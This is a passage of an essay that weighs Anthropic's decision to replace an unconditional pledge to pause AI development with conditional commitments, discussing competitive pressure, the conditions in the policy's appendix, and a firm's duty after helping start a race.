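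The magazine's headline suggests that some observers thought Anthropic had given up the most important part of the policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. An unconditional pledge to pause is a similar precaution against competitive pressure, and Anthropic removed it as that pressure grew. Anthropic can reply that a binding pledge is a mistake if the company needs to adapt, since a pause that leaves the most dangerous developers in front may protect nobody.

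The competition was also foreseeable. Anthropic writes that it recognised from the start that the later safeguards might be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would have stepped in by then. It could have made the pledge conditional in 2023. People who relied on the unconditional version have some reason to complain, even if the new policy is better.

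Whether the argument justifies going ahead depends on facts that Anthropic has not fully established. Anthropic concedes in the July 2026 version of the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It would have to show that its pause would not slow its rivals, that its safety research reduces the danger more than its models increase it, and that it could not do enough of that research while holding back its most capable models. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a leading company can stop for a time, though OpenAI says it lost ground as a result.

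A firm that sincerely relies on this justification should hold back whenever it does not apply, and Anthropic has partly promised to do this. Under an appendix to the policy, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay its model until its own safeguards are at least as good.

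Most real cases will probably fall between these two, with some rivals close behind and their safeguards hard to judge. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to. It is therefore not committed to delaying when it is uncertain about rivals, whereas British safety law requires a firm that wants to omit a precaution to prove its case. The argument about consequences is weakest in these uncertain cases, which are also where a company under commercial pressure has the strongest motive to believe it.

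Prior fault also matters. If a firm's earlier products drew rivals into the field or made them hurry, launching may now be the least bad option, but the firm is still responsible for helping to start the race and has a duty to look for a way out of it. Conditional promises are one way, because two firms that each agree to delay if the other does can no longer cite each other as a reason to launch. For that to work, each must let the other check its safeguards.
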